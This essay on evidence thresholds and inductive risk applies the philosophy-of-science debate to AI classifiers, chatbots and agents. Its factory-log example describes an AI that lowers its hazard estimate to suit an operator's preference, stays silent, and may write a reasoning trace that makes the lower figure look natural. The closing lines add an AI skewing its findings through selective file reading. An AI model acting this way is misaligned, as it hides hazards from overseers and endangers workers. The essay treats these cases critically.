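# When stakes should change how much evidence an AI system requires

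## Evidence thresholds and the cost of being wrong

An evidence threshold is the probability that a claim must reach before a system asserts it or acts on it. Every AI system that reads medical scans or answers factual questions has one, even if nobody chose it, because the evidence is never complete and the system has to commit at some point. The stakes are what is gained or lost, and by whom, if a judgment proves right or wrong. The threshold is contentious because where to set it seems to depend on the stakes, even though they are not evidence of whether the claim is true.

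The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953, *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*), who compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Suppose testing makes each claim 95% probable (the figure is not Rudner's). That is probably enough for the buckles, since the worst outcome is some returned belts. But a one-in-twenty chance of poisoning people is too high for any responsible manufacturer to ship the drug. Rudner concluded that how sure one needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. He also made the more disputed claim that scientists therefore make value judgments as part of doing science. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false claim, or rejecting a true one, when evidence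 is incomplete.

In this version of the two cases, the probability is the same but the decisions differ, so the probability and the decision must be distinct. Both are also distinct from the evidence. The evidence is the laboratory result, the probability estimate is how likely the claim is given that result, and the decision is whether to ship. Stakes matter at the decision step, where they determine how high the estimate must be to justify shipping.

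In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) recommends that a system first learn to estimate probabilities from the data as they stand, and only then compute its decisions from those estimates and the costs. As a result, it can be right to act as if the less probable possibility were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that it correctly judges to be probably legitimate, because it would lose the whole sum by approving a fraud and much less by annoying an honest customer.

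### Deriving the threshold

A system that decides whether to raise an alarm can make two kinds of error. It can raise an alarm when there is no hazard (a false alarm, or "false positive"), or fail to raise one when there is (a miss, or "false negative"). *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the example of airport security, where searching an innocent passenger is a far less serious error than letting a bomb onto the plane. In what follows, $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $C_M$ is the cost of a miss, and $p$ is the probability that the hazard is real.

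If the system raises the alarm, it errs with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. If it stays silent, it errs with probability $p$, at an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. The alarm is at least as cheap as silence when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} \le p\,C_M.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $C_{FA} \le p\,(C_{FA}+C_M)$, and dividing gives the threshold:

$$p \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}.$$

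The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so they can be measured in any common unit. When the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A system that picks the more likely answer therefore treats both errors as equally bad, even if its designers never considered the question.

The same fraction gives the threshold in Rudner's cases, with the harm of wrongly accepting the claim as the numerator. If shipping a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a harmless one, the manufacturer needs a probability of 0.999 that the drug is harmless, so 0.95 is far too low. If shipping bad buckles is twice as bad as scrapping good ones, a probability of 0.67 that the buckles are good is enough.

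Each error cost in the formula must be the difference between the cost of the error and the cost of the correct decision in the same situation. For example, *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) reproduces a 1991 estimate that an undetected case of lead poisoning costs $6,159. A detected case still costs $4,361, so missing it adds $1,798. Wrongly flagging a healthy person costs $168 and correctly clearing one costs $63, so a false alarm adds $105. The threshold is then 105/(105 + 1,798), or about 5.5%. Someone who used the total costs instead would get 2.7% and would flag people at about half the probability that the costs justify.

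Costs can also vary from case to case within one system. In Elkan's illustrative example of card payments, the bank loses $20 when it refuses an honest customer, gains $20 when it refuses a fraudster, and earns 2% of any honest payment it approves. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at a little under 4%. The threshold is lower for the larger payment only because the bank could lose more by approving it.

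Relying on $p$ in this way is safe only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true. For example, about nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated system puts at 0.9 are true. Large language models (AI models that learn from large amounts of text to do tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents) are often poorly calibrated. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a systematic tendency to overestimate probabilities, so that answers given a probability of 0.9 are right far less than 90% of the time. A system like this can apply the right threshold and still make bad decisions because its $p$ is too high.

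An outside observer can also mistake a change in a system's cutoff for a change in its evidence threshold. Many systems produce a raw score, and engineers set the cutoff on that score rather than on the probability. Kaivanto and Steel use tuberculosis as an example. They take a US estimate from 1971 that a false alarm costs 1/400 as much as a miss, which puts the evidence threshold at about 0.25%, and apply it to other countries for comparison. With a test of modest accuracy, the best cutoff in the United States, where they assume that 0.05% of people have the disease, flags 1.6% of healthy people. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the figure is 0.87%, the best cutoff flags 78% of them. The costs and the evidence threshold are the same in both places, but a given score means a higher probability of disease where the disease is more common, so the cutoff has to change to keep the threshold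 the same.

### Answering or abstaining

A system that answers questions can also abstain, which means declining to answer or decide, or passing the decision to a person. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instructed their automated grader to count a reply as abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses high uncertainty, or points out a problem in the question. An answer that takes the question as written and adds no adequate caveat does not count.

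Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, and abstaining earns 0. A system that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - (1-p)L$ points from answering. This is at least 0, and so at least as good as abstaining, when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the rule in this form in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* It is the alarm threshold with different labels. Answering wrongly loses $L$ points compared with abstaining, and abstaining when the answer would have been right forgoes one point. At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.6 points on average when $L$ is 1. When $L$ is 9, it is worth minus 1 point, so the system should abstain.

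The rule can also be used to find the penalty that produces a given threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but most tests of language models do not. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On those nine, $L = 0$, so the threshold is 0 and a wild guess is always worth making.

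When a system can abstain by referring a case to a person, the referral carries its own loss, and the system needs two thresholds instead of one. Suppose an alarm system has a loss of 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a miss, and 0.3 for a referral, which always leads to the right decision. To minimize expected loss, the system should stay silent when the probability of a real event is below about 0.03, raise the alarm when it is above 0.7, and refer everything in between to the reviewer.

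### One silence with two possible causes

Suppose an AI system reads a factory's safety log and must decide whether to alert the board, with no option to refer the matter elsewhere. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports an experiment that gave language models a similar log. Incidents rose from 1 to 2 to 4 over three quarters, while the company's own safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the regulator's reporting floor. The threshold matters here because careful readers could reasonably disagree about whether such a log warrants an alert. With an obvious fire hazard, any reasonable threshold would give the same result.

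Suppose the system estimates from the log that a serious hazard is 15% likely. A false alarm does 1 unit of harm (a wasted board meeting and an inspection), and a miss does 9. The threshold is 1/(1+9), or 0.10, so the system should alert the board. Then the factory fits automatic shut-offs, so that an undetected hazard would injure fewer people, and the harm from a miss drops to 4. The threshold rises to 1/(1+4), or 0.20, and the same 15% estimate no longer calls for an alert. This is a threshold shift, a change in the evidence required while the probability estimate stays the same.

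The defective version has no shut-offs, the costs are still 1 and 9, and the threshold is still 0.10. But the factory's operator would like there to be no hazard, and this leads the system to give too much weight to the coordinator's reassurance and too little to the run of incidents. Its estimate falls from 0.15 to 0.06, below the threshold, so it sends no alert. This is motivated distortion, which is a change in the probability estimate, or in the weight given to evidence, because one conclusion is preferred.

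| | Cost of false alarm | Cost of miss | Threshold | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Alert |
| Threshold shift | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Silence |
| Motivated distortion | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Silence |

The board receives nothing in either of the last two rows, but the consequences are very different. In a hundred such logs, about fifteen hazards are real if the 0.15 estimate was accurate. With the shut-offs, staying silent on all hundred leads to a loss of 60, while alerting on all hundred would lead to a loss of 85, so silence reduces the loss by 25. Without the shut-offs, silence leads to a loss of 135, compared with 85 for alerting, so the distortion has added 50 to the loss.

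Justifying a drop from 0.15 to 0.06 would take new evidence nearly three times as likely in a safe factory as in a hazardous one, and no new evidence has arrived. The distortion also affects decisions beyond the board's. A maintenance manager for whom an inspection is cheap might want to inspect at any probability above 0.08. If only the threshold had shifted, the estimate on file would still be 0.15 and the inspection would go ahead, but a manager who reads the distorted figure of 0.06 does nothing.

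Some threshold shifts can still be unjustified. A company could arrive at a cost of 4 by leaving out the losses of the workers who would get hurt. It would then be calculating correctly from the wrong costs, which is a different fault from misreading the log and needs a different remedy. The example leaves two questions. When may the cost of an error, or the wishes of whoever runs a system, change what the system reports? And how could someone who sees only that the system reported nothing find out which kind of change took place?

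With a language model, the obvious approach is to look at more than the silence. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows one for a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. The trace lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers, then concludes that the coffee bean fits better, especially given the mention of morning light. A trace for the safety log might work through the incident counts and the coordinator's remark in the same way, and a reader could see where the argument changed direction.

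One can also ask the model how likely the hazard is, but this elicited probability may differ from whatever drives the model's choices. Wang and colleagues rely on such numbers but acknowledge that a model's decisions might follow some internal estimate more closely than the stated one. The trace has a similar weakness because the same system generates it. If an operator's preference can lower the estimate from 0.15 to 0.06, it might also lead the system to write a trace in which 0.06 looks like the natural reading of the log.

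## Whether judging evidence requires weighing the costs of error

In the factory example, the costs of error affected the threshold but not the estimate of 0.15. Many philosophers of science doubt that anyone can judge evidence separately from the costs of error and leave those costs to whoever has to decide. They think that judging evidence already requires a view about which mistakes are worse. Their main argument, the argument from inductive risk, is about human scientists, but most of it also applies to AI systems.

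### Rudner's argument

Rudner's reasoning in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense of "bad".
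4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

The phrase "as scientists" matters because Rudner wanted to show that science itself includes a value judgment that nobody can leave out. It is easier to show only that scientists make value judgments, since they choose which problems to study and bring their personal preferences into the laboratory like anyone else. But a critic can reply that scientists choose a problem before the science starts, and that good scientists try to suppress their preferences.

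Rudner did not claim that scientists consciously weigh the ethical consequences of error. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought about the problem in those terms. If his argument is sound, a scientist who refuses to think about the consequences of error still sets a threshold for accepting a hypothesis, but does so haphazardly.

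### Reporting a probability instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956). MacGillivray's *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019) summarizes his view as being that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but only assign probabilities to them. One of his examples is a stock of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. Someone who plans to give the vaccine to children needs a much higher probability that it is safe than someone who plans to give it to laboratory animals. Both can use a scientist's estimate of that probability, whereas a single decision to "accept" that the vaccine is safe could not suit them both.

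Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to determine that a hypothesis has probability $p$ is just to accept another hypothesis, that the probability is $p$. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, then so does stating a probability. A critic who instead gives only a probability that the probability is $p$ faces the same objection, because that also means accepting a hypothesis.

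This regress is weaker than it looks, because a system can be 15% confident of something without accepting any further claim about its own confidence, just as a room can be at 15 degrees without anyone measuring it. Uncertainty about the probability also need not accumulate. Suppose a system gives equal weight to two models, one that puts the probability of a hazard at 0.1 and another that puts it at 0.2. Its overall probability is 0.15, and it should make the same choice between alerting and staying silent as a system that started with 0.15. MacGillivray makes this point about "second-order" uncertainty, and adds that risk assessors can separately report how far they expect new data to move the figure. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, draw on the philosopher Henschen to argue that the chain of probabilities is finite in practice. In a well-run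 study, it stops after a few steps, and researchers can put fairly precise bounds on the random error.

A regress also threatens Rudner's side. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, points out that if people had to weigh costs explicitly before forming any belief, they would first need beliefs about those costs. To form those beliefs, they would have to weigh the costs of being wrong about them, and so on without end.

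I would be surprising, then, if the regress alone could show that having a probability requires a value judgment.

A more modest point survives. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) observe in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that anyone who works out a probability has to decide how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise a figure to give. A more cautious answer is usually less informative, and they argue that no formula settles how much caution is enough.

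Jeffrey's reply suits a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories and can output a probability for each, as some medical classifiers do. Given the factory's log, a classifier could report only the probability of a hazard, 0.15. It could also report to the board that an alert is worth sending if a missed hazard is at least 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Making that conditional claim doesn't require judging how bad either error is. Uygun Tunç and Tunç list Henschen among the philosophers who recommend conditional or hedged claims of this kind.

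### Choices made before there is a number

A probability depends on data, and someone had to decide what to record. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists risk consequential errors when they choose a method, describe what they observe, or interpret the results. Someone who sees only the final probability may never learn of these choices.

Her main case concerns dioxins, a class of toxic pollutants. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study to set limits on them. In that study, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years, then looked for tumors on slides of the rats' livers. Robert Squire reread the slides of the female rats in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a team of seven pathologists reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The table shows how many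 rats had liver tumors according to each reading.

| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 (Dow) | 1980 (for the EPA) | 1990 (for the paper industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Nobody repeated the experiment between readings, so the differences come entirely from how people classified the same tissue. The 1990 team used a newer classification system meant to make such judgments clearer, but its members still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote.

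Douglas argues that a pathologist facing a borderline slide has to consider which error is worse. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation. Calling every one cancerous protects the public more fully but may impose needless costs on industry. These judgments had practical stakes, since Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

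All three readings found clearly more tumors at the two higher doses than in the undosed rats, so the conclusion that dioxin causes liver tumors in these rats did not depend on who read the slides, but the estimated size of the effect did. At the middle dose, the tumor rate exceeded the rate in undosed rats by about 30 percentage points in the first reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. This variation matters for Jeffrey's reply because a scientist who reports only probabilities needs to get the size of the effect right.

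One remedy, which Douglas agrees often helps, is to hide from the pathologists which rats received dioxin. If they then lean towards one kind of error, they should do so about equally for dosed and undosed rats. But at the higher doses the slides also showed acute liver damage, from which an experienced pathologist could tell roughly what dose the rat had received, and most of the borderline cases were at those doses.

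It is less clear from the case why the pathologists' readings differed. The new classification system probably explains part of the drop in 1990. The reading for the EPA found the most tumors and the reading for the paper industry the fewest. We would expect this if each side weighed the two errors differently, but also if each side tended to see what its sponsor hoped to see, and the counts in the table fit both explanations. Douglas defends only the weighing of errors, and says that wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it.

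A defender of Jeffrey can answer that the pathologists should have reported borderline slides as borderline, or given one count for each way of classifying them. That would have been better, but it works only for choices people notice they are making, and it becomes unwieldy as the number of choices grows.

The same problem affects classifiers because they learn from labels that people have assigned. Suppose engineers train one classifier on the 1980 readings and another on the 1990 readings, and each is well calibrated against its own labels. For slides from the middle dose, the first will give an average tumor probability of 54% and the second 18%. Both report only probabilities, as Jeffrey advises, but those probabilities already depend on how the pathologists handled borderline cases.

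Interpreting the results also required a choice. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxin has a safe dose below which it causes no cancer, and others assumed that the risk only shrinks as the dose falls. The rat study could not settle this, because even if a low dose gave one extra rat in a hundred a tumor, a group of 50 would show no extra tumor about 60% of the time. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose permitted dioxin levels about 100 times as high as those permitted by countries that did not, such as the United States. An analyst could present both models, but would still have to decide which models are worth including.

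### Putting a belief into words

Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which scientific advisers have to communicate. Even an adviser with a well-founded probability may be unable to report it exactly, because advisers' beliefs are usually more detailed than any report policymakers can use. The adviser therefore has to convert those beliefs into something coarser, and there may be more than one reasonable way to do so.

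The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. If an adviser's evidence supports a range from 85% to 93%, "very likely" may overstate the case and "likely" may understate it. The evidence does not settle which word to use, and the sensible choice seems to depend on what readers would do after each kind of mistake. Steele also uses the difference between private and public decisions to complete Rudner's point that stating a probability is an acceptance. This fixes the weakest part of the regress, because an adviser who publishes a figure has made a choice, even though holding a degree of belief doesn't require one.

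MacGillivray thinks that decision-makers share the responsibility and should learn to handle uncertainty in appropriate forms. This is fair to expect of a regulator with a technical staff, but less so of a person who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor.

A chatbot can state a probability when answering a yes-or-no question, but most replies contain many claims, and attaching a number to each would make them hard to read. If a reply contains twenty independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, all twenty will be right only about 36% of the time. If the chatbot includes only claims with a probability of 0.99, a reply of the same length will be entirely right about 82% of the time, but the chatbot may have to leave out much that is true and useful. Hicks and colleagues describe the same tension in risk assessment, where analysts say more because they want to state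 truths, but hedge because they want to avoid error. Putting the same caveat on every sentence doesn't resolve this tension, because readers can't tell which sentences to doubt.

Jeffrey's reply therefore covers only a small part of what a chatbot does. It covers somewhat more if the chatbot gives conditional advice, such as that a medicine is probably fine for most people but anyone about to drive should wait. But someone or something still has to choose which conditions to mention, and driving is worth mentioning because a mistake there could kill someone.

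### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi offered a different reply to Rudner in 1960. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses. But according to Uygun Tunç and Tunç, he found a hidden premise in Rudner's argument, that choosing to accept a hypothesis as true amounts to choosing to act on it in pursuit of some particular goal. Levi rejected that premise. Without it, the ethical consequences of acting on a hypothesis do not automatically affect whether to accept it as true.

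People can act on a hypothesis without believing it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç note that engineers use Newtonian mechanics while knowing that it is strictly false, and that governments sometimes act on weak evidence for a hypothesis without any scientist coming to believe it. In the factory example, the board should act on the hazard even though it probably isn't there.

Belief still involves a trade-off, because someone who cared only about avoiding false beliefs would believe nothing, while someone who cared only about having true ones would believe everything. Magnus argues that anyone who announces a judgment of fact strikes some balance between these aims, and that the theory of knowledge cannot determine what the balance should be. Levi accepted that investigators differ in caution, but he saw caution as part of the search for truth, not as an ethical judgment. His view seems right for a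 physicist privately making up their mind about a particle, but it is harder to defend once other people rely on the verdict. Douglas argues that when scientists speak with authority, they are as responsible as anyone else would be for the foreseeable effects of their statements.

An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as running code or sending messages with little human supervision, has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. Suppose an agent is tidying a server and thinks that a file is probably unused. Deleting the file and leaving it in place both have consequences. If deleting a file that is in use is 99 times as bad as keeping one that isn't, the agent should delete the file only if the probability that it is unused is at least 0.99. Under Levi's distinction, the agent must still weigh how bad each error would be, but the distinction suggests doing so when choosing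 whether to delete the file, not when estimating the probability that it is unused. Elkan makes a similar recommendation for classifiers.

Stakes can still affect an agent's estimate indirectly, through the amount of evidence it gathers. An agent has to decide when to stop looking for evidence, and that is a decision about action. It should probably search for references to a customer database before deleting it, but it need not do so for a temporary file. The search may change its estimate. That is fine, but the estimate should not change with the stakes if the evidence stays the same.

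### Whether social values are any less arbitrary

In a recent defense of value-freedom, Uygun Tunç and Tunç divide Rudner and Douglas's argument from inductive risk into two claims and reject both. The first is that science's own standards cannot determine how much evidence is enough, so any threshold it adopts is arbitrary. The second is that social values may legitimately set the threshold instead.

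Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue against the first claim by discussing significance levels. A test's significance level is the rate at which it would report an effect if there were none. Psychologists commonly use 5%, while particle physicists use about one in 3.5 million. Some philosophers have taken such differences as a sign that each field has its own values. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that fields differ in their typical sample sizes and in how many of the hypotheses they test are true, so the same general method of controlling error gives different levels.

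The reliability of positive results depends partly on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a test that detects 80% of real effects and has a significance level of 5%. They will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of their positive results are wrong. If 500 of the hypotheses had been true, the figure would be about 6%. Researchers in the first situation need a stricter significance level for their positive results to be equally reliable, whatever their values. The tuberculosis cutoffs in Lusaka and the United States differed for a similar reason.

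Against the second claim, they argue that social values do not make a threshold less arbitrary. Suppose researchers test whether a drug raises the risk of breast cancer, and decide for feminist reasons that missing a real danger is the worse error. They relax the significance level from 5% to 9%. The researchers then have to explain why a result at 8.99% counts as a finding and 9.01% does not, which is no easier than explaining the cutoff at 5%. They have also accepted more false positives, so they know less about whether the drug is dangerous.

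Another objection is that if values may move evidence thresholds, someone has to say how far. With no limit, a company could demand so much evidence that no harm from its product would ever count as proven, and an activist could demand so little that every suspected harm would. This would be much like letting people believe what they want. If standards of good evidence set the limit, then those standards determine how much evidence is enough, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç conclude that this is value-free science after all.

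They also argue that shared thresholds let researchers compare and combine studies, which becomes difficult if each study has its own. *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), a later version of their case, ties justification to the reliability of a procedure over many cases and treats value-freedom as an ideal that a whole community pursues over the long run.

MacGillivray reaches a similar conclusion from the practice of risk assessment. Regulators mostly want to know how large a risk is, and seldom need a verdict that something is "safe" or "unsafe". The harm done by overestimating a risk also depends on the response. A town that overestimates its flood risk may build a levee, move its residents or improve its evacuation plans, and each does a different amount of harm. An analyst who adjusted the estimate to account for that harm would need a separate estimate for each response.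 MacGillivray would rather have one neutral estimate and an explicit analysis of the decision, in which people can see and dispute the value judgments.

One reply comes from the philosopher Matthew Brown, whose view Uygun Tunç and Tunç discuss. He holds that some social values rest on better reasons than others, so relying on them need not be arbitrary. Uygun Tunç and Tunç answer that people would then need a further standard for deciding which values those are. Hicks and colleagues accept much of what MacGillivray says about formal methods but deny that these methods remove the need for judgment. Analysts who combine several models still have to choose how many to use, which ones, and which data to trust. MacGillivray also asks what authority scientists have to rank social harms. Hicks and colleagues reply that the values need not be the scientists' own, since they could come from public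 consultation or an agency's legal mandate.

The objection about sharp cutoffs is more serious for knowledge than for action. It is odd to say that a researcher knows something at 4.99% and does not know it at 5.01%. But a sharp cutoff for action does almost no harm near the boundary, because the options there are nearly equally good. In the factory, the threshold is 0.10. At a probability of 0.101, the expected cost is 0.899 for an alert and 0.909 for silence, so the wrong choice adds only about 0.01 to the expected cost.

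The objection about limits is also weaker when there is a definite decision to make. Values then enter only through how bad one error is relative to the other, and others can challenge a company that gives too little weight to its workers' injuries without discussing the incident log. Uygun Tunç and Tunç could accept this, since they agree that stakes matter to action.

Their defence still needs an exchange rate between errors. They describe scientists as looking for the best balance between making discoveries and being accurate, but "best" has no definite meaning until someone says how many missed discoveries are as bad as one false one. Even maximizing the number of correct verdicts sets a rate, because it treats the two errors as equally bad. They can say that a scientific community should set the rate with only the growth of knowledge in mind, which is plausible for pure research but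 less plausible for a hazard alarm.

Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes that the argument does not completely refute value-freedom but remains a powerful criticism of it. For AI systems, the defenders of value-freedom seem to be right about estimates. A model with millions of users cannot fit one probability to all of their stakes, and an estimate that changed with the stakes would be useless to anyone whose stakes were different. Rudner and Douglas seem to be right about cases where a system has to choose its words or act, and about many of the choices people make in building it.

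### Whose values, if the system has none

Magnus gives examples in which the values behind a threshold probably don't belong to the scientist who applies it, though Rudner wrote as if they did. A student may use the 5% significance level because a teacher said to, without knowing that it trades one kind of error against another. A physicist can order a Geiger counter from a catalog and never learn what compromises its designers made. Someone who relies on proprietary software may have no way of finding out. In each case the trade-off is still present, but it does not reflect the values of the person who forms the belief.

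Magnus contrasts them with Barry Marshall, who showed that bacteria can cause stomach ulcers. Marshall believed this before most of his colleagues did, at least partly because his research funding was running out and a discovery would have opened up a career in research. This may not have been a good reason to accept less evidence, but it was Marshall's own. A classifier has no career, so any values reflected in its threshold must be those of people.

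The values are often those of an institution, such as a committee that set a standard, and they may be out of date. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for the way a practice or an instrument carries past values forward after circumstances have changed. Suppose engineers chose a medical classifier's cutoff when follow-up scans were expensive. A hospital where scans are cheap would then miss patients because of a cost it does not face, even if nobody there ever judged those misses acceptable.

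A trade-off may also reflect nobody's values. Magnus imagines an engineer who cuts corners to meet a deadline, while the marketing department assures customers that the software is unbiased. The resulting errors do not reflect what the engineer, the company or the customers care about. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues found to reward guessing may be a real example. Their designers probably chose that scoring because it was simple, not because they thought wrong answers were harmless.

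Magnus does not conclude that people should constantly reopen these questions. A Geiger counter is useful because physicists can rely on it without reviewing its design each time. But institutions should be able to revisit a trade-off when values or circumstances change, so they need to know what the trade-off is. With a hazard alarm, someone can usually look up the cutoff and work out how bad a missed hazard would have to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify it. A chatbot's developer, though, may never have written down a threshold.

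## Which influences of values on judgment are legitimate

A company that demands near-certainty before admitting that its product is dangerous can say it is being careful about false alarms, and sometimes this will be true. If the consequences of error are allowed to affect how much evidence is enough, people need a way to distinguish that influence from a preference for one answer. In *For Values in Science*, Brown separates this problem from Rudner and Jeffrey's disagreement about whether science should be free of social values. The question of how to manage those values arises only for someone who has already given up on keeping science free of them.

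### Two roles for values

Douglas distinguishes two roles that a value can play in a choice. Its role is direct when it is itself a reason for the choice, and indirect when it only helps to settle whether the evidence is sufficient, by determining how bad each possible mistake would be. Douglas accepts direct roles in the decisions that surround scientific reasoning. For example, experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, however accurate the results. But when scientists describe data or assess a hypothesis, she allows ethical and social values only an indirect role.

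The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1965 that a value judgment can neither support nor undermine a factual hypothesis, but that choosing a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses requires saying how good or bad each outcome would be. In the factory example, neither the operator's wishes nor the harm of a missed hazard is evidence about whether there is a hazard, but the harm affects whether 15% is enough for an alert.

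Douglas bases the indirect role on an ordinary duty not to be reckless or negligent. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* (Douglas 2008) compares an expert to someone who shouts "Fire!" in a building. People often get hurt as they rush out, so the person should be reasonably sure before shouting, but shouldn't wait too long either.

### Motives and behavior

Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, agrees that something like the distinction between direct and indirect roles could be part of an ideal for good science, but he finds three versions of it. Hempel's is about logic. Another is about attitudes, and separates believing a claim from relying on it when acting. The version closest to Douglas's own is about consequences. Values play a direct role when a scientist wants the effects of getting a claim accepted, and an indirect role when the scientist worries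 about the effects of getting it wrong.

The version about consequences is hard to apply because different motives can lead to the same choice. Elliott imagines a government scientist who hates the chemical industry and chooses a model that tends to overestimate how harmful chemicals are. The scientist may want to avoid clearing a dangerous chemical or to cost the industry money, and may not know which. If three people on a team use the model and only one wants to hurt the industry, it is unclear whether their paper counts as bad science.

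Behavior over time gives some evidence about motives. Concern about error should matter less as evidence accumulates and error becomes less likely, but the influence of a wish for a particular conclusion may not fade. Elliott replies that this difference can take too long to appear, and that a stubborn scientist can always say that a mistake would be especially terrible.

Both difficulties are smaller for software. An engineer can give a system the same log repeatedly and change only what it is told about how bad each kind of error would be, whereas a pathologist can read a slide for the first time only once. The excuse that a mistake would be terrible is also easier to challenge when the probabilities are stated as numbers. A company that stays silent about a hazard it considers 95% likely can justify this only by claiming that a false alarm is more than 19 times as bad as a missed hazard.

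### Why some consequences should not count

Elliott also asks why scientists should consider the harm done by errors but not the good or harm done by accepting a true claim. A full cost-benefit analysis would include both, and the distinction between the two roles would then be irrelevant. Douglas can answer that scientists have a duty to avoid negligent harm but no duty to bring about the best outcome. Elliott thinks this answer needs more defense than she gives it.

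The threshold formula suggests a different answer. Suppose an alert embarrasses the company by an amount $e$ whether or not the hazard is real. The expected cost of alerting is then $(1-p)\,C_{FA} + e$, while silence still costs $p\,C_M$, so the threshold becomes

$$p \ge \frac{C_{FA}+e}{C_{FA}+C_M}.$$

With costs of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, an embarrassment of 3 raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.40. An embarrassment of 9 raises it to 1, and above 9, the company would keep quiet even about a hazard it was certain of. With error costs alone, the threshold stays below 1 as long as a miss does some harm, so strong enough evidence always leads to an alert. This is probably the best reason to let only error costs influence reports, since a report is of little use if no amount of evidence could have changed it.

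The restriction is too strict for many other actions. For example, evacuating a hospital harms some patients even if the fire is real. The person deciding whether to evacuate should consider that harm, but the person reporting the fire should not.

### Rival standards

Steel and Whyte (2012), in *Environmental justice, values, and scientific expertise*, reject both value-freedom and the distinction between direct and indirect roles. Resnik and Elliott (2023), in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, describe Steel and Whyte's alternative as a rule that social values must never override the values that help scientists reach the truth, such as rigor and consistency with the data. If two interpretations fit the data equally well, a scientist may choose the one that better protects public health, or even the one that is better for profits. Under this standard, Elliott's government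 scientist would be acting legitimately whatever the motive, provided the rival models were equally good. Steel and Whyte compared their standard with the direct/indirect distinction on a case of disputed environmental justice research, and concluded that theirs had several advantages.

Their standard is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on motives, but it also permits too much. Resnik and Elliott point out that a chemical manufacturer can choose not to measure whether its product affects hormones, and the study it does run may still be rigorous. They raise a similar problem for Douglas, since a company can skew research without treating profit as evidence. If a drug company funds ten trials and publishes only the five in which its drug did best, each published paper may be sound while the literature as a whole misleads. An AI system could skew its findings in a similar way by choosing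 which files to open.

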